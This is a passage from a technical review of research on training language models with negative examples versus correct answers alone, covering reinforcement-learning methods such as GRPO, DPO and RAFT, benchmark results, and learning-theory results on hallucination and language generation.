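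This resembles the latent-knowledge interpretation of Likra, since the model already had the ability and penalties brought it out in a mode where it had gone unused. Zhu and colleagues likewise conclude that penalties refine a model's existing knowledge instead of adding new behaviour. In their analysis, the probability taken from a wrong step goes mostly to alternatives that were already likely under the model.

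### How much reward to keep

Their weighted variant multiplies the rewards by 0.1 and keeps the penalties at full strength. On MATH it was best or tied for best at every k up to 64, and on AIME 2025 at every k above 1. Penalty-only training made the model noticeably worse when it continued for hundreds of update steps, but the weighted variant avoided this decline.

Rewards matter more for other models. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models, with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, as the standard. Penalty-only training kept up with DAPO's pass@32 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On Qwen3-8B-Base it made no steady progress and ended in garbled text, while reward-only training taught the same model to guess answers without working them out. On a third model, which had already learned long reasoning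 from DeepSeek-R1, either kind of training alone did damage. When Tang and colleagues varied the weights on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, penalties at twice the weight of rewards worked best. Both studies therefore support heavier penalties, but not dropping rewards altogether.

Wrong solutions may also influence the direction of an ordinary GRPO update more than right ones do. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) split the gradient by whether a solution scored above or below its group's average. For each weight matrix, it then compared the 128 strongest directions in each part with those in the full gradient. The below-average part was closer to the full gradient, with a mean angle of 28.0° compared with 40.5°, even though the above-average part was larger. The paper concludes that correcting errors drives learning more than reinforcing successes does. The angles are weak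 evidence for that, because they ignore sign (a gradient and its exact opposite would be 0° apart) and don't measure accuracy.

### Qwen models also improve under random rewards

A serious objection to these results is that they may depend on the model used. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem test drawn from MATH, by 21.4 points. Rewarding it for matching an incorrect answer raised accuracy by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Since random rewards can produce most of the gain, a gain from penalising wrong solutions may have little to do with their being wrong.

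Researchers disagree about what causes these gains. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* explains them by clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability and that can amplify habits from pre-training. Another possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorised answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes more broadly that random rewards help any model that can already produce the useful behaviour.

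Three findings weigh against this objection. Gains from random rewards largely disappear on AIME 2025, a contest held after the release of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whereas penalty-only training raised pass@1 there from 6.1% to 10.0%. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), researchers trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised, and it improved steadily only with correct rewards. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. Finally, a general tendency to improve under any training signal can't explain why penalties helped Qwen3-4B and rewards didn't, since both runs used the same problems.

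The objection still has some force. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change how spread out a model's probabilities are. Reward-only and penalty-only training also differ most visibly in this spread. Reward-only training concentrated probability on a few solutions, while penalty-only training kept the spread close to the base model's. A run that penalised randomly chosen solutions would show how much the labels contribute, but Zhu and colleagues don't report one.

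### Finding the step that went wrong

In earlier work, *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) tested two models outside the Qwen family, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems with solutions, modelled on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The baseline was fine-tuning on these solutions. Fine-tuning instead on correct solutions written by the fine-tuned model was as good as doubling the synthetic data. Adding well-chosen wrong solutions as negative examples was as good as having eight times as much synthetic data.

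Eight times as much synthetic data would cut the baseline's error rate by only about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. These estimates assume the trend the baseline followed, in which the error rate fell roughly as D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of synthetic examples.

Solutions marked correct can contain wrong steps, because the checker tests only the final answer. In one GSM8K problem, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give twice as much, so she still needs $5. A model's solution correctly added the gifts to get $45, then stated that Betty needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars, then that she needs 100 / 2 = 50, and finished with 50 − 45 = 5. Because the final answer is right, positive-only fine-tuning makes the whole solution more likely, including the wrong step that gives 200.

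Setlur and colleagues found that bad steps in otherwise correct solutions do harm. Training a model on more of its own correct solutions to the same problems stopped helping, and on GSM8K it eventually raised the error rate. When they deliberately inserted bad steps into correct solutions, the model trained on those solutions performed worse than the model that had written them.

Their remedy is to give each step its own credit. Let Q(i) be the probability of reaching the right answer after step i, which they estimated by having the model continue from that point several times. The advantage of step i is the change it makes:

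A(i) = Q(i) − Q(i − 1)

Suppose that 80% of continuations starting just before the line about $200 succeed, compared with 30% of those starting just after it. (These numbers are invented.) That line then has an advantage of −0.5, even though this solution still reached the correct answer.

In most of their experiments, Setlur and colleagues sampled eight wrong solutions per problem and cut each one off at the first step where Q was lowest. The truncated solutions became the rejected responses in DPO pairs, with correct solutions as the chosen ones. They also analysed an idealised version in which both responses share an opening and differ only in the next step. The likelihood of the opening then cancels out of the DPO loss, so the loss depends only on that next step. They proved that DPO on suitably drawn pairs of this kind has the same optimum as training that weights the log-likelihood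 of each step by exp(A / β). With β at 0.1, the line about $200 would get less than 1% of the weight of a step with zero advantage.

Locating the error was essential. Ordinary DPO, which paired correct solutions with wrong ones while ignoring where the wrong ones failed, did no better than supervised fine-tuning, even after Setlur and colleagues tuned β. They also cut solutions with correct final answers at weak steps and used the fragments as rejected responses, which further lowered the error rate on MATH.

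The eightfold figure measures synthetic data, not computation, and estimating Q requires many extra samples, each graded by a checker. The benefit also depends on the starting model. On a toy path-finding task, per-step training helped models trained briefly on correct paths, but not one trained long enough to memorise them.

### Problems on which every attempt fails

GRPO provides no training signal from a problem if all eight solutions are wrong, because each reward then equals the group average and every weight is zero. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, studied such problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a training set on which the model initially succeeded less than 20% of the time. Just before the model first solved a problem, its failed solutions tended to show more uncertainty in their opening tokens.

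The NAPO method runs GRPO as usual when at least one solution is right. When all are wrong, it most heavily penalises those whose uncertainty is concentrated in the first fifth of the text, on the reasoning that the model can still change course there. Compared with GRPO, NAPO raised pass@256 from 70.0% to 80.0% on AIME 2024 (three more problems) and from 46.7% to 53.3% on AIME 2025 (two more). Pass@1 changed little, rising from 28.3% to 29.9% on AIME 2024 and falling from 13.5% to 12.2% on AIME 2025. Results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were mixed.

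Cruder penalties did worse than GRPO, which ignores these problems. Giving every failed solution the same small penalty left pass@1 on AIME 2024 about 20 points below NAPO's, and therefore far below GRPO's. The weighted variant from Zhu, Xia and colleagues also did badly, although Zhu, Liu and colleagues raised its reward weight to 0.5 for these harder problems. Its pass@1 on AIME 2024 was 15.2%, about half of GRPO's, and its pass@256 was below the untrained model's. A likely reason is the difficulty of the problems. The base model gets most MATH problems right, so penalties there fall on a minority of its solutions, but on this training set they fall on nearly everything it writes.

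### Recognising a wrong answer

Getting more mathematical answers right also differs from rejecting false facts. A model can work out a mathematical answer, so when a penalty discourages one line of reasoning, another may succeed. It can't derive the year two countries signed a treaty, so making one wrong year less likely helps only if the right year is already among the likelier alternatives. Per-step training comes closer to penalising false statements, but it scores a step by whether it leads to the right answer, so a true but distracting step can score badly and a false one that the model usually corrects can score well.

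*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) tested recognition directly, though with computer programs instead of facts. The models read two to five programs written for the same task and had to pick the only fully correct one without running any of them. The researchers compared GRPO with a method that trained only on the model's correct verdicts. The negative examples were the model's own wrong verdicts and the reasoning behind them.

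Learning from wrong verdicts raised accuracy by about 12.6 points at all three model sizes (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters). The smallest positive-only model picked the correct program 32.3% of the time, barely better than the 32.1% expected from guessing. At the larger sizes, positive-only training stalled or made the model worse. Even with a majority vote over eight attempts, the positive-only models were less accurate than the GRPO models were with one. All methods had the same number of updates but not the same budget. At the largest size, each GRPO step cost about $37, compared with $13 for a positive-only step.

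The advantage was much smaller on a harder test, in which the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their test cases. GRPO's lead fell as model size increased, from 7.1 points for the smallest model to 4.3 and then 1.6 for the largest. The two methods did about equally well when the models had to rank all the programs in this test by quality. Venkatkrishna and colleagues had trained every model on easy comparisons, in which the wrong programs failed at least half of their test cases, so the models may have had too little practice with plausible errors.

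## What learning theory says about training on correct examples only

Learning theory studies whether a learner that sees only valid strings can learn to tell them from invalid ones, a general question that experiments on particular models can't settle. E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) gave the classic answer, which is that it usually can't. Since 2024, computer scientists have extended his framework to language models.

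### A guess that no valid example can correct

In Gold's framework, a language is any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English. Recent work on hallucination takes the language to be the set of all true statements. The learner has a list of candidate languages and knows that one of them is the target. A teacher presents the target's strings one at a time, in any order, and eventually includes every one. After each string, the learner guesses a language and gets no feedback on the guess. The learner identifies the target in the limit if every guess from some finite point on is correct, even if it doesn't know when it has reached that point.

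A simple family of languages shows the difficulty. Let the strings be integers. One candidate language is "every integer", and the others are "every integer from a upward", one for each integer a. Suppose the target is "from 3 upward" and the learner guesses "every integer". The teacher will present only 3, 4, 5 and so on, which all fit the guess, so the learner never finds out that it has overgeneralised.

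A cautious learner could instead guess "from the lowest number so far upward". That works for every target except "every integer", where lower numbers keep arriving and the guess is never right. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) adapts an argument from earlier proofs to show that no strategy works for the whole family. The teacher starts with 0, 1, 2, 3 and continues upward until the learner guesses "from 0 upward", as it eventually must if it can identify that language. The teacher then presents −1 and continues upward until the learner guesses "from −1 upward", then presents −2, and so on. Over time the teacher presents every integer, so the target is "every integer", but the learner makes infinitely many wrong guesses.

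Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which families of languages avoid this problem. Her condition, as stated in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), is that every language in the family has a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings that is not fully contained in any smaller language in the family that lies inside it. The language "every integer" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers also fits inside the smaller language "all integers from a upward" for some a.

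Labelled invalid strings remove the obstacle. Gold proved that a learner can identify any target on a countable list of candidates (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) if the teacher eventually presents every possible string with a correct label, valid or invalid. The learner guesses the first candidate that fits all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate before the target mislabels some string, so the learner rules it out once that string appears. Only finitely many candidates come before the target, so the learner eventually settles on it.

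In the integer family, a single invalid number rules out "every integer", after which the cautious strategy works. Near misses are more informative here. If 3 is valid and 2 is invalid, the target must be "from 3 upward". If the invalid number is −1,000,000 instead, about a million candidates remain.

### Generating valid strings is easier

A language model only has to produce text that belongs to the language it has learned, without identifying that language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's setting but asked the learner to output a string at each step. The learner generates in the limit if, after some finite number of steps, every output is a valid string that the teacher hasn't yet presented.

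They proved that this is always possible from valid strings alone. The theorem assumes a countable list of infinite languages, a teacher who makes no mistakes and eventually presents every string of the target, and a learner that can check whether any string belongs to any candidate. The learner can't check strings against the target because it doesn't know which candidate is the target. In the integer family, the learner can output one more than the largest number it has seen, which is valid whichever candidate is the target.

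The general method looks for a candidate small enough to contain only valid strings. At step t, the learner takes the first t candidates and discards any that lack a string the teacher has presented. It calls a remaining candidate "critical" if that candidate is a subset of every remaining candidate earlier in the list. Each critical candidate is therefore a subset of the one before it. The target eventually becomes critical and stays critical, because the teacher's strings eliminate every earlier candidate that doesn't contain the target. From then on, the last critical candidate is either the target or a subset of it, so any unseen string from that candidate is valid.

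So positive-only training does not have to lead to false statements in this setting, and the strongest version of the case against it is wrong. The method's weakness is that its last critical candidate can keep shrinking, so the learner stops making errors but may produce strings from an ever narrower part of the language.

### The cost in breadth

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that this narrowing is usually unavoidable. They required a generator to be consistent (it can't output an invalid string) and to have breadth (it can output every valid string it hasn't seen). Their examples are drawn independently from a distribution that gives positive probability to all valid strings and no others.

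They proved that if the list is countable and Gold's learner can't identify its languages from valid strings, no generator in a large class achieves both consistency and breadth, even with unlimited data. The class consists of generators for which some procedure can determine whether a given string is a possible output, and it includes every model that generates text one token at a time. If such a generator had both properties, someone could identify the target language by comparing the generator's possible outputs with each candidate, which contradicts the assumption. Consistency alone is easier to achieve, since the probability of failure can fall exponentially with the number of examples.

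Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, went further and found that the trade-off is inherent in generation in the limit. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that, for generators whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing, allowing a finite number of valid strings to be missed doesn't remove the trade-off. They also cite a later algorithm by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei that meets a weaker goal, eventually making no errors while covering a substantial part of the target. Tolerating errors doesn't always increase breadth, though. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a family in which no amount of hallucination does so. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026), a generator that must also produce preferred strings promptly can achieve breadth only by hallucinating, though the hallucination can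 be rare.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for any countable list of candidate languages, a generator that also sees labelled invalid strings can produce only valid strings (consistency) while still covering the full range of them (breadth). In their proof, the generator first identifies the target language and then generates from it. The proof assumes that every possible string, valid or not, has some chance of appearing in the training data with its correct label. They conclude that feedback after pre-training can reduce hallucination without narrowing what a model can write.

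The definition of consistency makes that conclusion hard to apply to real models. A softmax never gives a token zero probability, even after a penalty, so a model sampling directly from it can produce any string, including every false one. The theorem is informative only about systems that exclude unlikely tokens when sampling, and it doesn't cover how often a model makes false statements.

### Detecting hallucinations

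*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) shows that recognising false statements is as hard as identifying the target language. In its setup, a detector sees strings from the target language and can check whether any given string is among a language model's possible outputs. It must eventually decide correctly whether all those outputs are valid. The setup assumes that the list of candidate languages is countable, that the detector can check whether a string belongs to each candidate, and that the examples contain no errors.

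Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can recognize hallucinations from valid strings alone exactly when a learner can identify the languages on the list. In the integer family, a model that can output every integer hallucinates unless the target is "every integer", and a detector can't determine whether it is from valid examples alone.

Their example of a case where detection is impossible is mistaken. Each language in it consists of the multiples of some positive number, and a learner can identify these languages by guessing "multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far". By their theorem, detection is therefore possible. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem.

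When the teacher labels every possible string, detection becomes possible for any countable list. Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training with human feedback. But the detector in their proof reports a hallucination when a string labelled invalid is among the model's possible outputs, so it catches an error only after the teacher has labelled that exact string. The proof therefore doesn't show that a detector can learn from one false statement to recognise another, which a practical system would need to do.

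### Generating is at least as hard as classifying

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a bound on the error rate itself. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test if a simple rule turns its probabilities into verdicts. The rule accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They proved that

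err ≥ 2 × err(class) − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err(class) is the share of test statements that the rule misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability of the statements that the rule accepts under the model and under the training distribution. The theorem assumes that the training distribution contains no errors and that the set of plausible statements is finite.

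In the proof, 2 × err(class) is the share of training text that the rule rejects plus the share of possible errors that it accepts, because the two halves of the test have equal weight. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so accepted errors make up at least as large a share of its output as of all possible errors. The share of its output that the rule rejects is within δ of the share of training text that the rule rejects. At most |V|/|E| of the output can be valid but rejected, because each such statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the rejected output must be errors.

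Suppose a model states the birthday of a randomly chosen person. It always gives the right date for 80% of people and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for the rest. The rule accepts the correct birthdays of that 80% and rejects everything else, so its only mistakes are rejecting the true birthdays of the other 20%, which make up 10% of the test. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. The model and the training distribution both give the accepted statements a total probability of 0.8, so δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × 0.10 − 0.003, or 19.7%, just under the model's actual error rate of 19.9%.

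Kalai and colleagues estimate how much a model doesn't know from the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. They expect a newly pre-trained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of those facts appear only once.

The bound is weaker support for negative examples than it may seem, because the labelled errors appear only in the imagined test and the model never trains on them. A model can also avoid the errors the bound predicts by becoming miscalibrated. If the model in the example gave only the birthdays it had learned, it would make no errors, and δ would be 0.2, enough to cancel the bound. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and they attribute its persistence after later training to tests that reward guessing. Positive examples could cause this miscalibration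 too, because "I don't know" is a correct answer to a question that the model can't answer.

For multiple-choice questions with one right answer and C options, they prove a version without δ:

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

where opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given kind can achieve with any single probability threshold. With four options and an opt of 20%, every model of that kind must put at least 30% of its probability on wrong options. The bound concerns the answers a model generates, not how it ranks the options.

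### How much applies to a pretrained model

Results in the limit don't specify how many examples a learner needs. In *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) found that learning to generate from valid strings alone can require infeasibly many examples, even for regular languages, one of the simplest classes in computer science. This weakens the optimistic theorem about positive-only learning. The theorems that favour negative examples have a similar gap. They assume labels for every possible string, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled strings a detector needs.

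A few hundred labels may add nothing in this framework. In *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025) let the learner query whether particular strings belong to the target. If the learner can generate from a family with finitely many queries, it can also do so with none, but unlimited queries let it generate from more families. This result doesn't require breadth, and a single label can matter for identification, as in the integer family.

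Likra also seems to work by a different mechanism from the one in the theorems. Gold's learner uses an invalid string to eliminate candidates that contain it. Likra's wrong answers didn't come from the test, so they could eliminate very little about its questions unless pre-training had already narrowed the candidates. On the latent-knowledge reading, perhaps only two remained, "plausible answers" and its subset "correct answers". Labelling "salt water" wrong would then eliminate "plausible answers", which the correct answer "table salt" can't do because it fits both.

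Even then, correct answers should be enough for an ideal learner that weighs probabilities. If each question has four equally plausible answers and only one is correct, a correct example is four times as likely under the rule "give correct answers" as under the rule "give plausible answers". Five examples would make the odds more than 1,000 to 1. In Hamdan and Yuret's experiments, positive-only fine-tuning on thousands of examples produced no such switch to the "correct answers" rule. If this reasoning is right, the obstacle was how the model trained or how the test scored it, not a lack of information in the correct answers.

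Pre-training text doesn't match the assumptions either. Karbasi and colleagues treat it as a list of valid statements with no errors, but real text contains many unlabelled falsehoods. Bai and colleagues constructed families in which a single false string among the examples makes generation impossible. Contrasts can be more robust to errors. Li, Jiang and colleagues studied pairs of strings in which exactly one is valid, without revealing which. Suppose every string is valid except one. A list of valid strings that may contain one mistake can include every string, so the learner can't find the exception. But every correct pair must contain the exception, so the learner can identify it even if any finite number of pairs are wrong. With clean data, these pairs are less useful than valid strings. Preference pairs contain more information because they also mark which response is better.

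Real text also contains negative information, because true sentences can rule out false ones, as in "Salt water is a mixture, not a compound". If, for every statement, each candidate language contained either the statement or its denial but not both, no candidate could lie strictly inside another. Angluin's condition would then hold, and a learner could identify the correct language from valid strings alone. The same is true if every question has exactly one right answer and the learner knows there is only one, since "table salt" then rules out "salt water". Real text meets these conditions only in part. Writers correct common misconceptions but rarely deny obscure falsehoods, such as a wrong birthday for a little-known person, and many questions have several right answers, such as "table salt" and "sodium chloride" in this example.

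## The case for training on correct answers alone

An ideal learner would need only a few correct answers to learn to answer correctly. For real models, supporters of positive-only fine-tuning can argue more modestly that good correct answers produce most of the improvement, and that much of the gain researchers credit to negative examples has other causes, such as which problems stay in the training set or how good the preferred responses are.

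### Keeping right solutions and discarding wrong ones

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence for this view. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with a much simpler method called RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning). In each round of RAFT, the model writes several solutions to each problem, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model is trained on the rest with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. An improved version, RAFT++, adds two techniques from GRPO. It reweights each solution to account for how the model has changed since writing it, and it limits how far one update can change the model.

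The comparison also included Reinforce, which gives right solutions a weight of +1 and wrong ones a weight of −1. Xiong and colleagues tuned each method's settings separately. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on three mathematics tests with 16 attempts per problem.

| Method | Treatment of wrong solutions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
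| RAFT | ignores them | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | ignores them | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | penalises all of them | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | penalises them relative to the group average | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | penalises them only on problems with mixed results | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++, which ignores wrong solutions in training, achieved 99% of GRPO's improvement on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 95% on the Llama model. Over many attempts, the Qwen model gave a wrong final answer 43.9% of the time after RAFT++ and 43.7% after GRPO, so ignoring wrong solutions hardly made the model more likely to produce them. The Llama result deserves more weight, since the Qwen model can improve even under random rewards.

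In Xiong and colleagues' formulation, Reinforce differs from RAFT++ essentially in penalising wrong solutions instead of ignoring them. With those penalties, it scored 2.2 points lower than RAFT++ on one model and 3.4 points lower on the other. The researchers suggest that a label based only on the final answer is too coarse to make a good penalty.

### Problems that the model never solves

Reinforce and GRPO both penalise wrong solutions, so something else must explain why GRPO does better. Xiong and colleagues attribute most of the difference to problems where all of the model's solutions (four per problem in these experiments) are wrong. Reinforce penalises all four, whereas GRPO gives them zero weight, which in effect drops the problem.

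Adding this filter to Reinforce gives Reinforce-Rej, which drops problems whose four solutions are all wrong or all right. It closed the whole gap to GRPO on both models. In separate runs on the Llama model, dropping only the all-wrong problems improved training reward the most, while dropping only the all-right ones helped little. The evidence for those runs is training curves, not final test scores, so the exact share of the gap that the all-wrong problems explain is unknown.

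One run, which subtracted each problem's average reward, doesn't fit the explanation well. This subtraction also gives zero weight to every solution of a problem with no correct solutions, so on its own it should have helped Reinforce almost as much as the filter did. But it didn't raise the training reward at all, and the model drifted further from its starting point, so something besides filtering probably contributes.

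Reinforce-Rej still penalises wrong solutions when the model also finds a right one, and it beat RAFT++ by 0.3 and 0.9 points. These results suggest that penalties help a little on problems the model can sometimes solve and do harm on problems it can't. In the NAPO experiments, crude penalties on unsolved problems also gave poor results.

### The chosen response in DPO

DPO always trains on a rejected response, but the chosen response could still produce most of the benefit. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested this by varying the two separately. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, and used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt.

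On the 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, changing the rejected response made little difference. When the chosen response was always the best one, scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, ranged from 33.6 to 36.5. When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the chosen response from low quality to best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. This also widened the quality gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues built more datasets to separate the effects. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4.

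They also compared supervised fine-tuning on the best responses alone with a version of DPO in which the rejected responses were fresh samples from the model being trained. DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8, up from 12.7 before training. The two methods were within one point of each other on the other four tests.

A short calculation explains the similarity. When β is small, every pair gets nearly the same weight, so the rejected responses contribute the average of ∇ log p(y | x) over samples y from the model itself. That average is

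Σ p(y | x) ∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ Σ p(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

The sums run over all possible responses, whose probabilities add up to one, so the terms for rejected responses cancel out on average. This leaves the supervised loss on the chosen responses and a weak pull towards the reference model. But the calculation assumes that nobody checks whether the rejected responses are bad. If training penalises only the model's wrong answers, these terms don't cancel, so the result is weak evidence about training on labelled errors.

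Another of their results bears more directly on rejecting falsehoods. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, the starting model scored 46.8. Supervised fine-tuning on the best responses raised this to 57.1, and DPO, which paired those responses with the worst ones as rejected examples, raised it to 62.2. The best responses alone produced about two thirds of the gain here, compared with 97% on AlpacaEval 2.

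### Learning from the difference between two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started from the same model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They argue that the difference in quality between two responses can improve a model even when both are too weak to be worth imitating.

In one pilot experiment, researchers removed every UltraFeedback response that came from a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining chosen responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same chosen responses, paired with still weaker ones, raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5. Since imitating the chosen responses lowered the score, the rejected responses must have supplied useful information.

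In a toy experiment, a model used an average of 5.9 bold headings per response before training. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Preferring two to three lowered it to 1.1, and pairing three headings with three left the average almost unchanged. So the model learned from the pairs whether to use more or fewer headings, and went past both examples.

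A formula that Pan and colleagues derive shows how this can happen. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions p₊ and p₋, the model that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) × [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]^(1/β)

where p₀ is the reference model. The ratio has the same form as the one in Likra's score, but here it changes the model that generates the answers. Suppose that the reference model and the rejected responses are split evenly between "table salt" and "salt water", and that 60% of the chosen responses say "table salt". With β at 1, the trained model also says "table salt" 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the ratio of 1.5 between the two answers becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the model says "table salt" 98% of the time. Pan and colleagues use the case of β = 1 to argue that chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve,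 but at realistic settings their own formula allows a model to do much better than its examples.

In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer responses from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a model half that size. The Tülu model's average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as a judge. Training it to prefer responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to those from a 0.5-billion one still raised its TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 52.1, although those two models score only 46.5 and 45.4.

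The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Geng and colleagues trained on 21 pairings of Qwen models and found that a wider quality gap helped only up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale. Pan and colleagues found that widening the gap did little, which is what we would expect if their pairs were already beyond that level. The studies do conflict over the chosen response. Geng and colleagues found that improving it hardly helped once it was as good as the model's own work, whereas Pan and colleagues found large gains. Both could be right if the low-quality chosen responses in Pan and colleagues' study were worse than what the model already wrote. The gains also depend on the test, since better chosen responses had an advantage of 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 0.7 points in grade-school mathematics.

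Rejected responses may add little to positive-only fine-tuning when the model has excellent answers to imitate, but if those answers are mediocre, the contrast between them and the rejected responses can be the only useful part of the data.

### Imitating wrong solutions is a different method

Some studies that report benefits from "negative examples" use ordinary supervised fine-tuning with wrong solutions as the target, which makes those solutions more likely instead of penalising them. This is like training Likra's negative head and using it by itself.

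Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, had Qwen3-8B write long solutions to mathematics problems, then fine-tuned other models on either only the solutions with right final answers or only those with wrong ones. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, made a similar comparison with 19,000 solutions of each kind to the same problems. The table gives accuracy in percent.

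| Model trained | Test | Before | Imitating right solutions | Imitating wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 41.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General reasoning | 44.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 52.8 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 39.4 | 34.0 |

The first two rows come from Tian and colleagues, who found that imitating wrong mathematical solutions transferred better to general reasoning than imitating correct ones, by about 10 to 15 points across all five models they trained. In the last two rows, from Yang and colleagues, models that imitated wrong solutions scored 5 to 11 points lower on competition mathematics than those that imitated correct ones.

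These results conflict less than they seem because they come from different tests. When Tian and colleagues trained their own 14-billion-parameter model, right solutions also worked better in mathematics, by 4.5 points. In both studies, imitating wrong solutions was far better than no training. On the AIME contests, wrong solutions produced about three quarters of the gain that right solutions did. A long solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many sound steps and useful habits, such as checking one's work and trying another approach, which the model can learn by imitation.

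The better transfer needs another explanation, and part of it may be that training on right solutions did harm. Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score fell from 66.5 to 42.0 after training on right solutions, but only to 62.1 after training on wrong ones. Tian and colleagues argue that the wrong solutions are more varied and so discourage the model from memorising a narrow set of templates. In line with that account, Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.6 on general reasoning after training on both kinds, almost as high as after training on wrong solutions alone. Difficulty could also matter, since the problems a model gets wrong are usually harder.

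Many of the solutions marked wrong may have contained no mathematical errors. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors in 3,660 wrong mathematical solutions. It put 2,599 of them (71%) in a category called "Evaluation System" and only 27 under calculation. If the category means what its name suggests, the marking was at fault in those 2,599 cases.

Neither study shows that a model learned to reject errors. The training raised the likelihood of wrong solutions, and the tests measured how often the models reached right answers. Tian and colleagues cite Hamdan and Yuret to argue that discarding wrong solutions wastes useful data, but the two methods treat wrong answers in opposite ways, since Hamdan and Yuret's method, Likra, subtracts what its negative head has learned.

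### Teaching errors through critiques and corrections

Ordinary fine-tuning can also teach a model about wrong answers without making it imitate them. The wrong answer goes into the prompt, and the training target is a correct statement about it. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, used the loss

L(CFT) = −Σₜ log p(cₜ | x, y, c₁…cₜ₋₁)

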